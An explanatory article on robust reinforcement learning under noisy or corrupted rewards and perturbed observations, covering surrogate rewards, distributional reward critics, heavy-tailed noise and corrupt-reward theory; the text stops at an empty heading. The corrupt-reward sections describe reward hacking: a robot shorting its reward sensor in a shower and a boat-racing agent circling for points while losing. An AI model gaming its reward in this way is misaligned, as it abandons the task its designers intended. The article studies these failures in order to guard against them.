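# Robust reinforcement learning against noisy rewards and perturbed observations, and its limits

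## How a reinforcement learner works and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score (the reward) for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, and AI developers use it to train language models on mathematics problems and computer tasks. A broken sensor, a careless grader or an attacker can introduce errors into the reward or into the agent's observations of its surroundings. Robust reinforcement learning covers the methods that keep the training, or the resulting behaviour, sound despite such errors.

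The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a household robot might have to clean the kitchen floor in a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a bathroom. The robot's state is the room it is in, and its actions are to drive to another room, clean, or wait. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action in the current state. The reward function gives 1 for cleaning the kitchen, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, earlier states and actions don't help predict what happens next.

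The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually discounted so that each reward is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives from the hall to the kitchen (reward 0) and then cleans (reward 1) has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

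The robot has access to all of this only through sensors. A position sensor reports which room it is in, and a reward sensor reports how well it has cleaned. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes the general case, in which each state produces an observation with some probability. An ordinary MDP is the special case where the observation and the state are the same. Similarly, the true reward, which the designers want maximised, can differ from the observed reward, which is the number the learner receives.

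### One update with numbers

Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the difference between the learner's prediction and the new estimate from this step.

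Suppose the robot is in the hall early in training and values "drive to the kitchen" at 0.5. It drives there and receives a reward of 0. Its highest estimate for an action in the kitchen is 0.8, for cleaning. The new target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the TD error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.522, a small step towards the correct value of 0.9. Because the reward was 0, the whole target came from the robot's earlier estimate of the kitchen's value, so a mistake in one estimate can pass into others.

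### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each action. The agent acts for a while with its current policy, and the method then computes an advantage for each action taken, which is how much better or worse it did than the learner's average from the same situation. The method changes the network's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, with a stronger change the further the advantage is from zero.

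A plain policy gradient doesn't limit how far one batch of experience can move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which removes the incentive for large changes. PPO divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the robot cleaned with probability 0.5 under the old policy, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.6 when cleaning has a positive advantage, and lowering it helps only down to 0.4 when the advantage is negative. PPO uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped scores, so changes that make the objective worse still count in full.

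Limiting how far each update moves the policy matters a great deal. Schulman's team trained on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor any other penalty on large changes, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy ended up far worse than the random policy it had started from. The updates were too large; nobody had tampered with the rewards or observations. PPO's clipping rule is still the reference point in 2026, even for *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes removing the clip. But clipping only restricts how far the policy moves, so PPO still takes a modest step in the wrong direction when an advantage has the wrong sign.

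To estimate advantages, PPO trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the value of each state. The advantage estimate for an action is a weighted sum of the TD errors at that step and the steps after it, with smaller weights for later steps. One false reward therefore changes the estimates for the action just taken and the actions that led up to it.

For language models, the critic is a burden because it is often as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that work, and a verifier scores them. The verifier is the program or model that grades answers during training. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter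 model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming more like the answers "marked as correct" and less like the others. Verifiers make mistakes, so some answers are marked incorrectly.

If only one answer in a group of four is right, correct grading gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and advantages of about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the wrong answers, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages become +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then reinforces that wrong answer as strongly as the right one, and the error also changes the advantages of the three answers that the verifier graded correctly.

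A false acceptance does more harm in a group with no right answer. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the answers succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question apart from a term that holds it near its starting point. A single false acceptance in an all-wrong group gives that wrong answer an advantage of +1.73, and everything the model then learns from the question comes from the error.

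### Where errors enter the loop

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty robotics and control tasks. It places faults at four points in the loop between agent and environment: the observed state, the observed reward, the action, and the environment itself, whose transitions may differ from those the designers expected. The table below shows the results of repeating the robot's Q-learning update with one fault at a time. The robot's best estimate for the bathroom is 0.2. The last row adds a fault outside those four points, in the learner's arithmetic.

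| Fault | Reward received | Best next value | TD error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | +0.22 | 0.522 |
| Reward: sensor reads 1 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.22 | 0.622 |
| Observation: sensor reports the bathroom | 0 | 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.468 |
| Action: steering fault sends the robot to the bathroom | 0 | 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.468 |
| Transition: robot slides into the bathroom on a wet floor | 0 | 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.468 |
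| Update: correct data, wrong sign | 0 | 0.8 | +0.22 | 0.478 |

Three of the faults produce the same numbers, so the robot can't distinguish them from this one update, yet they call for different responses. If the steering or floor problem persists, driving to the kitchen is worth less than the robot thought, and it is right to lower its estimate. If only the position sensor is at fault, the robot is actually in the kitchen and has learned something false. The sensor fault also harms its next decision, because it will choose an action as if it were in the bathroom.

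The same terms apply to language models. The prompt and the text so far are the observation, the model's output is the action, and the verifier supplies the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses a vision model to judge whether an agent has completed its task, and treats its verdicts as a noisy yes-or-no reward.

The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. Wrong rewards can do damage only during training, because a policy that has stopped learning no longer uses them. Observation errors can harm training, the finished policy's behaviour, or both. Gu and colleagues added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot trained with PPO. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell most when the noise appeared only at test time. *Learning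 to Act under Noise* (2026) found a related weakness in language-model agents. Standard reinforcement learning improved their scores in clean environments, but much of the gain disappeared in noisy ones. Training with deliberate perturbations improved performance in noisy environments and, more surprisingly, in clean ones too.

Errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors with a mean of zero average out over many trials. If the reward sensor reads a little high as often as it reads a little low, the robot's average reward for cleaning is still about right. Systematic errors persist, and more experience can reinforce them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. In the flat described above,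 an observed reward of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted return of 10, compared with 1 for cleaning the kitchen, so more experience makes the robot more confident in choosing the shower.

In adversarial error, an opponent picks the most damaging error available. In one *Robust Gymnasium* experiment, a language model received the task description and the current state and reward, then supplied false observations to a simulated four-legged robot. PPO's performance dropped further than under uniform random noise from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8, so the size of an error is evidently a poor guide to the harm it does.

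All these errors reach the learner through its data. The table's last row describes a different kind of error, which *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) tested on well-performing checkpoints of a PPO agent. For a period of further training, the experiment flipped the sign of each advantage with probability p. The environment did not change. On average, flipping multiplies the intended update by 1 − 2p, so the learner keeps 40% of its signal at p = 0.3, has only noise at 0.5, and moves away from what works at 0.7. The damage ranged from a mild loss to training collapse, a large drop in performance from which a learner recovers slowly or never. Random sign flips are artificial, but a critic with badly wrong predictions can also turn a good action's advantage negative, even when every sensor is accurate.

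### Robust to what?

No method protects against all of these errors, so the word "robust" means little unless the errors are specified. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines robustness with respect to specific uncertainties. Many of the methods it covers pose the problem as a game. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, an imagined adversary picks the worst member of it, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return in that worst case. The changes the adversary is allowed to make determine which errors the resulting policy can withstand. The survey groups methods by whether the adversary targets transition probabilities, outside forces on the system, actions or observations. It has no separate category for errors in the reward.

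*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) starts from a nominal model of the environment, such as a simulator, and sets one numerical limit on how far the real transition probabilities may differ from the model's and another on how far the rewards may. These limits define a robust Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent plans for the worst environment they allow. The guarantee does not hold outside the limits. If the limits are large, the policy prepares for very unlikely worst cases and gets less return in ordinary ones.

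For the household robot, a guarantee might cover position errors of up to half a metre, but not larger ones or errors in the reward sensor. Gu and colleagues think existing robust policies remain vulnerable in practice partly because designers build each one for a single type of disruption, while real systems face several.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that robust methods deal with particular sources of uncertainty, such as noisy rewards or perturbed observations, but give the learner no explicit way to judge whether its learning is currently reliable. Their sign-flipping experiment shows why this could matter. The rewards and observations were all correct, so a filter for bad rewards would have had nothing to remove, and a policy trained to withstand false observations would have encountered none. It is less clear whether the criticism applies to robust methods in general, since some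 of them compute quantities, such as disagreement between several predictions, that might serve as a warning.

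## Random reward noise and how to correct it

Reward errors that are purely random and occur at fixed rates are the easiest to correct. A designer who knows the rates can adjust the observed rewards so that their average equals the true reward, without identifying which readings were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) brought this correction to reinforcement learning from earlier work on mislabelled training data.

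A confusion matrix describes the noise. It has a row for each true reward and a column for each observed reward, and each entry is the probability of observing the column's reward when the row's reward is the true one. If there are only two possible rewards, r₊ and r₋, two error rates determine the whole matrix. The rate e₊ is the probability that a true r₊ is observed as r₋, and e₋ is the probability that a true r₋ is observed as r₊.

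| True reward | Chance of reading r₊ | Chance of reading r₋ |
|---|---|---|
| r₊ | 1 − e₊ | e₊ |
| r₋ | e₋ | 1 − e₋ |

The basic model uses the same matrix in every state, so it doesn't cover faults like the shower that short-circuits the reward sensor.

### How noise changes the average reward

Suppose the household robot's reward sensor misses 20% of successful cleanings (e₊ = 0.2) and reports a success on 30% of the steps that had none (e₋ = 0.3). The average reading is then 0.8 after a success and 0.3 otherwise. In general, the average is (1 − e₊)r₊ + e₊r₋ when the true reward is r₊, and e₋r₊ + (1 − e₋)r₋ when it is r₋. Both cases fit one formula:

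average observed reward = J × true reward + b

where J = 1 − e₊ − e₋ and b = e₋r₊ + e₊r₋

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the sensor's true-positive rate, 1 − e₊, minus its false-positive rate, e₋. The noise shrinks the difference between the two rewards to J times its original size and shifts both rewards by b. For the robot, J is 0.5 and b is 0.3.

If every episode lasts T steps, a policy's expected observed return is J times its true return, plus b(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). The second term is the same for all policies, so when J is positive, the policy with the highest true return also has the highest expected observed return. If J is zero, all policies have the same expected observed return, and if J is negative, the ranking reverses.

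This argument fails if the agent can end the episode early, because it collects b only until the episode ends. Cleaning the kitchen ends the robot's episode, with an average reading of 0.8. Waiting there forever gives an average reading of 0.3 per step, for a discounted return of 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. For a robot that learns from these readings, the best policy is never to clean, even though J is well above zero.

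Noise that makes the average reward negative can favour ending an episode early. In CartPole, a standard test, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 per step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues turned each +1 into −1 with probability 0.7. The average observed reward became −0.4 per step, so dropping the pole as soon as possible gave the best observed return. Five standard algorithms scored between 12 and 57 out of 200.

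Learned reward functions can have the same problem. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that, when episode lengths vary, adding a constant to a learned reward can change whether ending the episode is desirable. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with all-positive rewards ran to the time limit in every environment and failed the task. All-negative rewards worked well where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could also end without the task being finished, the agents ended them that way and succeeded less often.

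Even when a shift in rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, it can affect how the agent learns it. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) treats a constant shift as a change in the learner's starting estimates. If every reward goes up, actions the agent has tried look better than untried ones, and it explores less. This may partly explain a mixed result in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which added Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 to the rewards of simulated robots. The standard soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm did worse on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and on the four-legged Ant, but better on the one-legged Hopper. A bonus for every step encourages Hopper to stay upright and prolong the episode, but this can't fully explain the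 result because Ant's episodes can normally end early too.

### The surrogate reward

Wang and colleagues' correction replaces each reading with a surrogate reward, chosen so that the average equals the true reward. Call the surrogates R₊ for a reading of r₊ and R₋ for a reading of r₋. They have to satisfy two equations:

(1 − e₊)R₊ + e₊R₋ = r₊

e₋R₊ + (1 − e₋)R₋ = r₋

The solution is

R₊ = [(1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋] / J

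R₋ = [(1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊] / J

This is the same as subtracting b from the reading and dividing by J. For the robot, a reading of 1 becomes (1 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.4, and a reading of 0 becomes (0 − 0.3) / 0.5 = −0.6. After a successful cleaning, the corrected reading averages 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 1. After any other step, it averages 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × (−0.6) = 0. Waiting forever is worth nothing again, so the robot should clean.

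No individual surrogate equals the true reward, though, and the values become more extreme as J approaches zero. The table gives the variance of the surrogate when the true reward is 1, and the number of independent readings needed to reduce the standard error of their average to 0.1.

| e₊ | e₋ | J | Surrogates for readings of 1 and 0 | Variance | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 and −0.6 | 0.64 | 64 |
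| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 and −2 | 6 | 600 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.5 and −4.5 | 24.75 | 2,475 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 25.5 and −24.5 | 624.75 | 62,475 |

The correction isn't really the cause of this, because dividing by J magnifies the signal and the noise equally. In the last row, the average readings for good and bad outcomes were only 0.51 and 0.49 before the correction. But large surrogates do make individual updates erratic. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the surrogate with the uncorrected reward, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

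With three or more reward levels, noise can change the best policy even in episodes of fixed length. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the sensor reads 60% of the 2s as 0 but makes no other mistakes. The best outcome then has an average reading of 0.8, which is lower than the middle outcome's reading of 1. If C is the confusion matrix and R is the list of true rewards, the surrogate rewards are C⁻¹R. Here they are 0, 1 and 5, so the best outcome averages 0.4 × 5 = 2, its true reward. The method works only if C has an inverse, which in the two-reward case means that J isn't zero. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each as one level. Narrower intervals lose less detail but leave more error rates to estimate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction to language-model training.

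Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the optimal values with probability 1, given a finite MDP and the usual conditions on the learning rate. For a version of Q-learning that can request a sample for any state and action from a simulator, they also proved an upper bound on the number of samples needed to get within a chosen distance of the best return. The bound grows with 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. With two possible rewards, det(C) equals J, so halving J quadruples the bound. Both results assume that the learner knows the confusion matrix.

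### When the error rates are unknown

Designers rarely know the error rates, so Wang and colleagues estimate them during training. The learner stores the readings for each pair of state and action and takes the most common one as the true reward. It then counts how often the readings differ from that value, pools the counts over all pairs, and computes the surrogates from the resulting matrix. If the robot cleans the kitchen ten times and reads a reward of 1 eight times, the learner takes 1 as the true reward and estimates e₊ as 0.2 from those ten readings.

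This only works if the true reward for a given state and action is always the same. Suppose cleaning succeeds 80% of the time. A perfect sensor would then produce the same pattern of readings as a sensor that misses 20% of successes on a robot that always succeeds, and the learner couldn't distinguish the two cases.

The learner also has to visit the same state many times, so for CartPole, Wang and colleagues grouped the continuous states into 80 cells. For Atari games, where the state is an image, they treated 32 adjacent images as one state and kept readings for only the latest 1,000 states.

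The average CartPole scores below are for plain Q-learning and dueling DQN, a neural-network version of it. The noise rate is the probability that a +1 reward becomes a −1.

| Noise rate | Algorithm | Uncorrected | Surrogate, known rates | Surrogate, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Q-learning | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| 0.1 | Dueling DQN | 187.8 | 181.4 | 185.6 |
| 0.3 | Q-learning | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
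| 0.3 | Dueling DQN | 168.6 | 198.7 | 200.0 |
| 0.7 | Q-learning | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| 0.7 | Dueling DQN | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

The correction makes little difference at a noise rate of 0.1, but at 0.7 the agent learns the task only with it. Smoothing alone doesn't help much, because averaging the reward readings removes their random variation but not their bias. Dueling DQN scored only 14.7 at a noise rate of 0.7 when it used averaged readings without the surrogate.

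The success with estimated rates at a noise rate of 0.7 is odd. When 70% of the readings are wrong, the most common reading is wrong, so the published voting rule should pick −1 as the true reward. Presumably the implementation used more than the vote. The scores with known rates don't have this problem.

On five Atari games, Wang and colleagues reported that surrogate rewards with estimated noise rates improved PPO's average score by 84.6% at a noise rate of 0.1 and 80.8% at 0.3. The second figure is the increase in the games' combined score, and most of it came from Carnival, which rose from 920 to 4,094. Phoenix stayed level and Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. Most of these experiments used three random seeds, which is few for results this uneven.

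In some runs the surrogate even beat the true reward. Wang and colleagues guess that the leftover noise makes the agent explore more.

### The distributional reward critic

The surrogate method uses only the reward reading and ignores the agent's situation and action. But similar actions in similar situations usually earn similar rewards, so a neural network can learn to predict the reward, and its predictions can be used to spot wrong readings. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) does this with a network called a distributional reward critic (DRC). Unlike PPO's critic, which predicts long-term value, the DRC predicts the reward for a single step.

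The noise model divides the reward range into equal intervals and shifts some rewards by a whole number of intervals, with probabilities given by a confusion matrix. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 in five intervals of width 2, and noise turns a true reward of 6.5 into 2.5, two intervals too low. The network takes the state, the action and the next state, and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval. If the interval from 6 to 8 is the most likely, the method moves the observed reward up two intervals, back to 6.5. The learner then trains on the corrected reward.

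Ordinary classification training would penalize small and large errors equally. Chen and colleagues give larger errors more weight so that the network doesn't treat rare high rewards as noise early in training. This raised the average score on HalfCheetah from 852 to 2,127.

DRC still requires the number of intervals and the reward range as inputs. A general version, GDRC, estimates both. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and tracks their prediction loss, which rises as the intervals get finer and levels off near the true number. For the range, it uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of rewards from the latest 20 rounds of training, because older data would keep the estimated range too low as the agent improves. With clean rewards, keeping all the data cut GDRC's HalfCheetah score from 2,698 to 1,668.

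Unlike the surrogate method, GDRC therefore doesn't need a small set of possible rewards, many visits to the same state, or knowledge of the matrix. It still assumes that the noise depends only on the true reward, and that the same state, action and next state always produce the same true reward. Because it picks the most likely interval, it also needs the correct interval to be the most common reading. The main experiments made this condition easy to meet. Even when the noise moved 70% of rewards, it scattered them over at least five other intervals, so the correct one kept 30% of the readings and the others averaged 14% or less.

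Chen and colleagues tested four simulated robots with three numbers of intervals and four noise rates, or 48 settings, using 50 random seeds. DRC came first or within 5% of first in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the best rival, an older method that predicts the average reward. GDRC also did so in 44 settings when compared only with methods that need no prior information. The surrogate method, which received the true confusion matrix, did well on Hopper and on Reacher, a robot arm. It did worse than uncorrected PPO on HalfCheetah and on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues left a scaling factor for the surrogates at 1, since it cannot be tuned without seeing the true rewards.

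Those 48 settings used exactly the kind of noise that DRC models. With continuous noise, GDRC's lead was smaller. It won or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the average-reward method did so in 7. When noise sometimes replaced the reward with a random number between −1 and 1, uncorrected PPO outscored GDRC on HalfCheetah, 2,779 to 2,332. On Reacher, with replacements drawn from the whole reward range, GDRC did better, scoring −8.4 to PPO's −31.4.

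Zero-mean Gaussian noise did PPO little harm on three of the four robots. On Hopper, PPO averaged 2,699 with the noise and 2,123 without it, which fits the guess about exploration. On Reacher, PPO's score fell from −4.9 to −10.1, but GDRC did no better, at −10.9. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also found that simulated robots often learned surprisingly well from inaccurate reward models, though the swimming robot was more sensitive than Hopper or HalfCheetah. So a correction is worth adding mainly when the noise is biased, and a designer should check for bias first.

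### Heavy-tailed noise

Averaging helps much less when a few readings are enormous. In the earlier Q-learning update, a single false reward of 1,000 would raise the robot's estimate from 0.5 to about 100. Heavy-tailed noise produces such values often enough that its variance can be infinite. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) gives financial prices and network routing times as real examples.

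Two robust averages can replace the ordinary average of noisy rewards. The truncated mean counts a reading as zero if it exceeds a limit, and raises the limit as readings accumulate so that it doesn't discard genuine large rewards forever. The median of means splits the readings into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. With eight readings of 1 and one of 1,000, the ordinary mean is 112. Three blocks of three have means of 1, 1 and 334, and their median is 1. In practice, Q-learning can use only the truncated mean, because the median of means would require reprocessing the whole history at every step.

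Zhuang and Sui assume that the average of |reward|^(1+ε) is finite for some known ε between 0 and 1. They measure regret, the reward the agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. The part due to noisy rewards grows as T^(1/(1+ε)), where T is the number of steps. At ε = 1, the variance is finite and regret grows with the square root of T. At ε = 0.05, the value in their experiments, the exponent is about 0.95, so the guaranteed limit on average loss per step shrinks very slowly. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the exponent 1/(1+ε) in the worst case. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) extended the theory to large state spaces with a linear structure, again with a matching lower bound.

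Truncation did better in practice than this might suggest. Zhuang and Sui added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards in MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and ran each method with 24 seeds. A deep Q-learning agent with the rising limit soon found a near-optimal policy. Agents with no limit, or with a fixed limit of ±5, got stuck in worse policies.

Trimmed averages can also protect against a small share of arbitrary false rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) computes a trimmed average for each state-action pair, and adds a threshold because a pair with few visits doesn't have enough readings to trim safely. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) splits the readings in half and uses one half to set a lower and an upper limit. It then moves any reading in the other half that falls outside these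 limits to the nearest one before averaging. The formula for the limits only makes sense if false readings are below about 6% of the total, so the method would not help with the sensor that misreads 20% or 30% of the time.

Neural-network learners seldom visit exactly the same state twice, so they can't easily keep a history for each state. Kobayashi (2026), in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, instead limits the effect of large TD errors by passing value estimates through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. In a simple case, a TD error of 100 changes the estimate only about twice as much as an error of 1. Kobayashi tested the method on HalfCheetah and an object-pushing task with 28 seeds, and it held up well on both. Max-min entropy, a variant of SAC, did best on HalfCheetah for most score thresholds but was fragile on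 the pushing task. The tests combined noisy rewards with two other disturbances, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from handling reward noise. Damping large errors would also do little about the bias caused by CartPole's false −1s, because they aren't extreme values.

Designers who can't model the noise can plan for the worst case over an uncertainty set of rewards around a base reward. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a set contains many rewards that rank all policies identically. In their two-state example, both actions lead to the same place, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change how policies rank. An adversary searching for the worst reward from noisy estimates can waste steps on such changes. Liu and colleagues remove them before the search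 and prove that the best worst-case return stays the same. Across their benchmarks, the method earned higher returns than other robust methods, and its returns fell less when they shifted the rewards.

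## Systematic reward corruption

The noise corrections above rely on errors that vary from one reading to the next. But when the shower short-circuits the house robot's reward sensor, the sensor reads 1 on every visit, whatever the true reward, so averaging doesn't help. The surrogate reward doesn't help either, because the constant reading gives the sensor a Youden's index of zero there.

Everitt and colleagues describe such faults with a corrupt reward MDP. This is an ordinary MDP plus a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward the agent observes:

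observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. C changes every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in the kitchen.

The other main example comes from a real experiment with a boat-racing game. The agent found that it could earn a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, even though it lost every race. The score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted, though no sensor had failed. In this model, C therefore inflates the reward on the loop and leaves it unchanged on the rest of the course.

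In the basic noise model, the observed reward is random, and its distribution depends only on the true reward. When rewards are corrupted, the observed reward also depends on the state, and a corrupted state gives the same false reading on every visit. The agent's choices therefore determine how often it encounters the error, and an agent that seeks high observed rewards will go to states where the readings are too high.

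### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can't guarantee good performance if the corruption could be anything. They measure regret in true reward over t steps, and worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the environments the agent might face. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

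The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image.

1. Take any environment and reverse its true rewards, so that a state worth r becomes worth 1 − r.
2. Replace the corruption function C_s(x) with C_s(1 − x), which undoes the reversal. Every state now shows the same observed reward as before.
3. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a true reward of G in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image.
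4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in the original. The policy that collects m there is the best one in the mirror image, where it collects t − m.
5. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m.
6. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original. Choosing the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

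Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 per step, and the kitchen, where it observes 0. Either both observed rewards are correct or they are swapped. If the robot spends 70 steps in the shower, its regret is 30 in the first case and 70 in the second. The lowest regret it can guarantee is 50, which it achieves by ignoring the observed rewards and splitting its time evenly.

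More experience doesn't help, because the proof holds for any t. The policy may also use the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards, so the theorem also applies to a learner that monitors itself using only those data.

Learning from demonstrations can run into the same problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example with a single state and an unknown amount of corruption. If the demonstrations show an expert choosing one action 80% of the time, the expert may always choose it, with 20% of the demonstrations corrupted, or may choose it 80% of the time, with no corruption.

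The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it allows for environments in which nearly every reward is reversed. In each mirror pair, every state with a true reward other than 0.5 must be corrupt in at least one of the two environments, so assuming that fewer than half of those states are corrupt rules out all the mirror pairs. But agents can still fail badly under much stronger assumptions.

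### Safe states and a limit on corrupt ones

Everitt and colleagues assume that designers have made some states safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They considered limiting the size of each error instead, but the errors in all their examples exceed such a limit. For example, the robot in the shower observes a reward of 1 when the true reward is close to 0.

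Suppose the robot can go straight to any of ten risky rooms and stay there. The rooms' observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two rooms are corrupt. A standard learner settles in the room with an observed reward of 1. With two corrupt rooms, that room's true reward could be 0.1, and the room with an observed reward of 0.1 could have a true reward of 1. The robot would then lose 0.9 at every step compared with staying in the best room.

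A Bayesian agent instead starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and maximises the expected true reward. It might distrust the reading of 1 and settle in the room that reads 0.8. But the same readings are compatible with an environment where that room has a true reward of 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that, with n risky states, both kinds of agent can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, close to the maximum possible. Safe states don't prevent this, because the agent can't infer the rewards in other rooms from an accurate reading in the lab.

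This is a worst-case result. If the Bayesian agent's starting probabilities are realistic, it does as well on average as any policy can. But if they're badly wrong, the agent may never be able to correct them from the observed rewards.

### Evidence about one state from another

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so the robot has no way to check the reward it observes in the shower from anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can receive a report about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. It could also learn from stories that describe good and bad outcomes, or from the behaviour of people who know the goal.

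Methods that let an agent receive reports about one state while in another assume that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, not on which state the report describes. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If the agent hears in both rooms that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, these values must be correct, since otherwise both rooms would be corrupt. A standard learner sees only a 0 in A and a 1 in B. Either reading could be false, but not both, so the rooms could be worth 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

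In general, an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can receive a report about each state from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q reports are false, so most are true. In both cases, the agent's average regret per step falls to zero over time.

The theorem guarantees success in finite time, but that time may be very long. The proof uses an agent that moves at random. For an open 5-by-5 grid with five actions, it gives an upper bound of about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps on the expected learning time, though an agent that explores sensibly should need far fewer.

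Watching people may not provide enough independent evidence, because their actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states. A person prefers the first, but the robot gets no evidence of this preference there and always misreads the person's action in the second. If the robot thinks corruption is unlikely, it concludes that the person prefers the second state, so it stays there.

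Decoupled feedback works better for the shower than for the boat race. A short circuit in the shower doesn't affect the feedback the robot gets in the kitchen. The boat's score, however, comes from a rule that gives too many points for the targets, and the error is the same wherever the agent consults the rule, so a majority vote would confirm it. The designers need feedback based on a different standard, such as that of a person who wants the boat to win.

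### Choosing at random among good options

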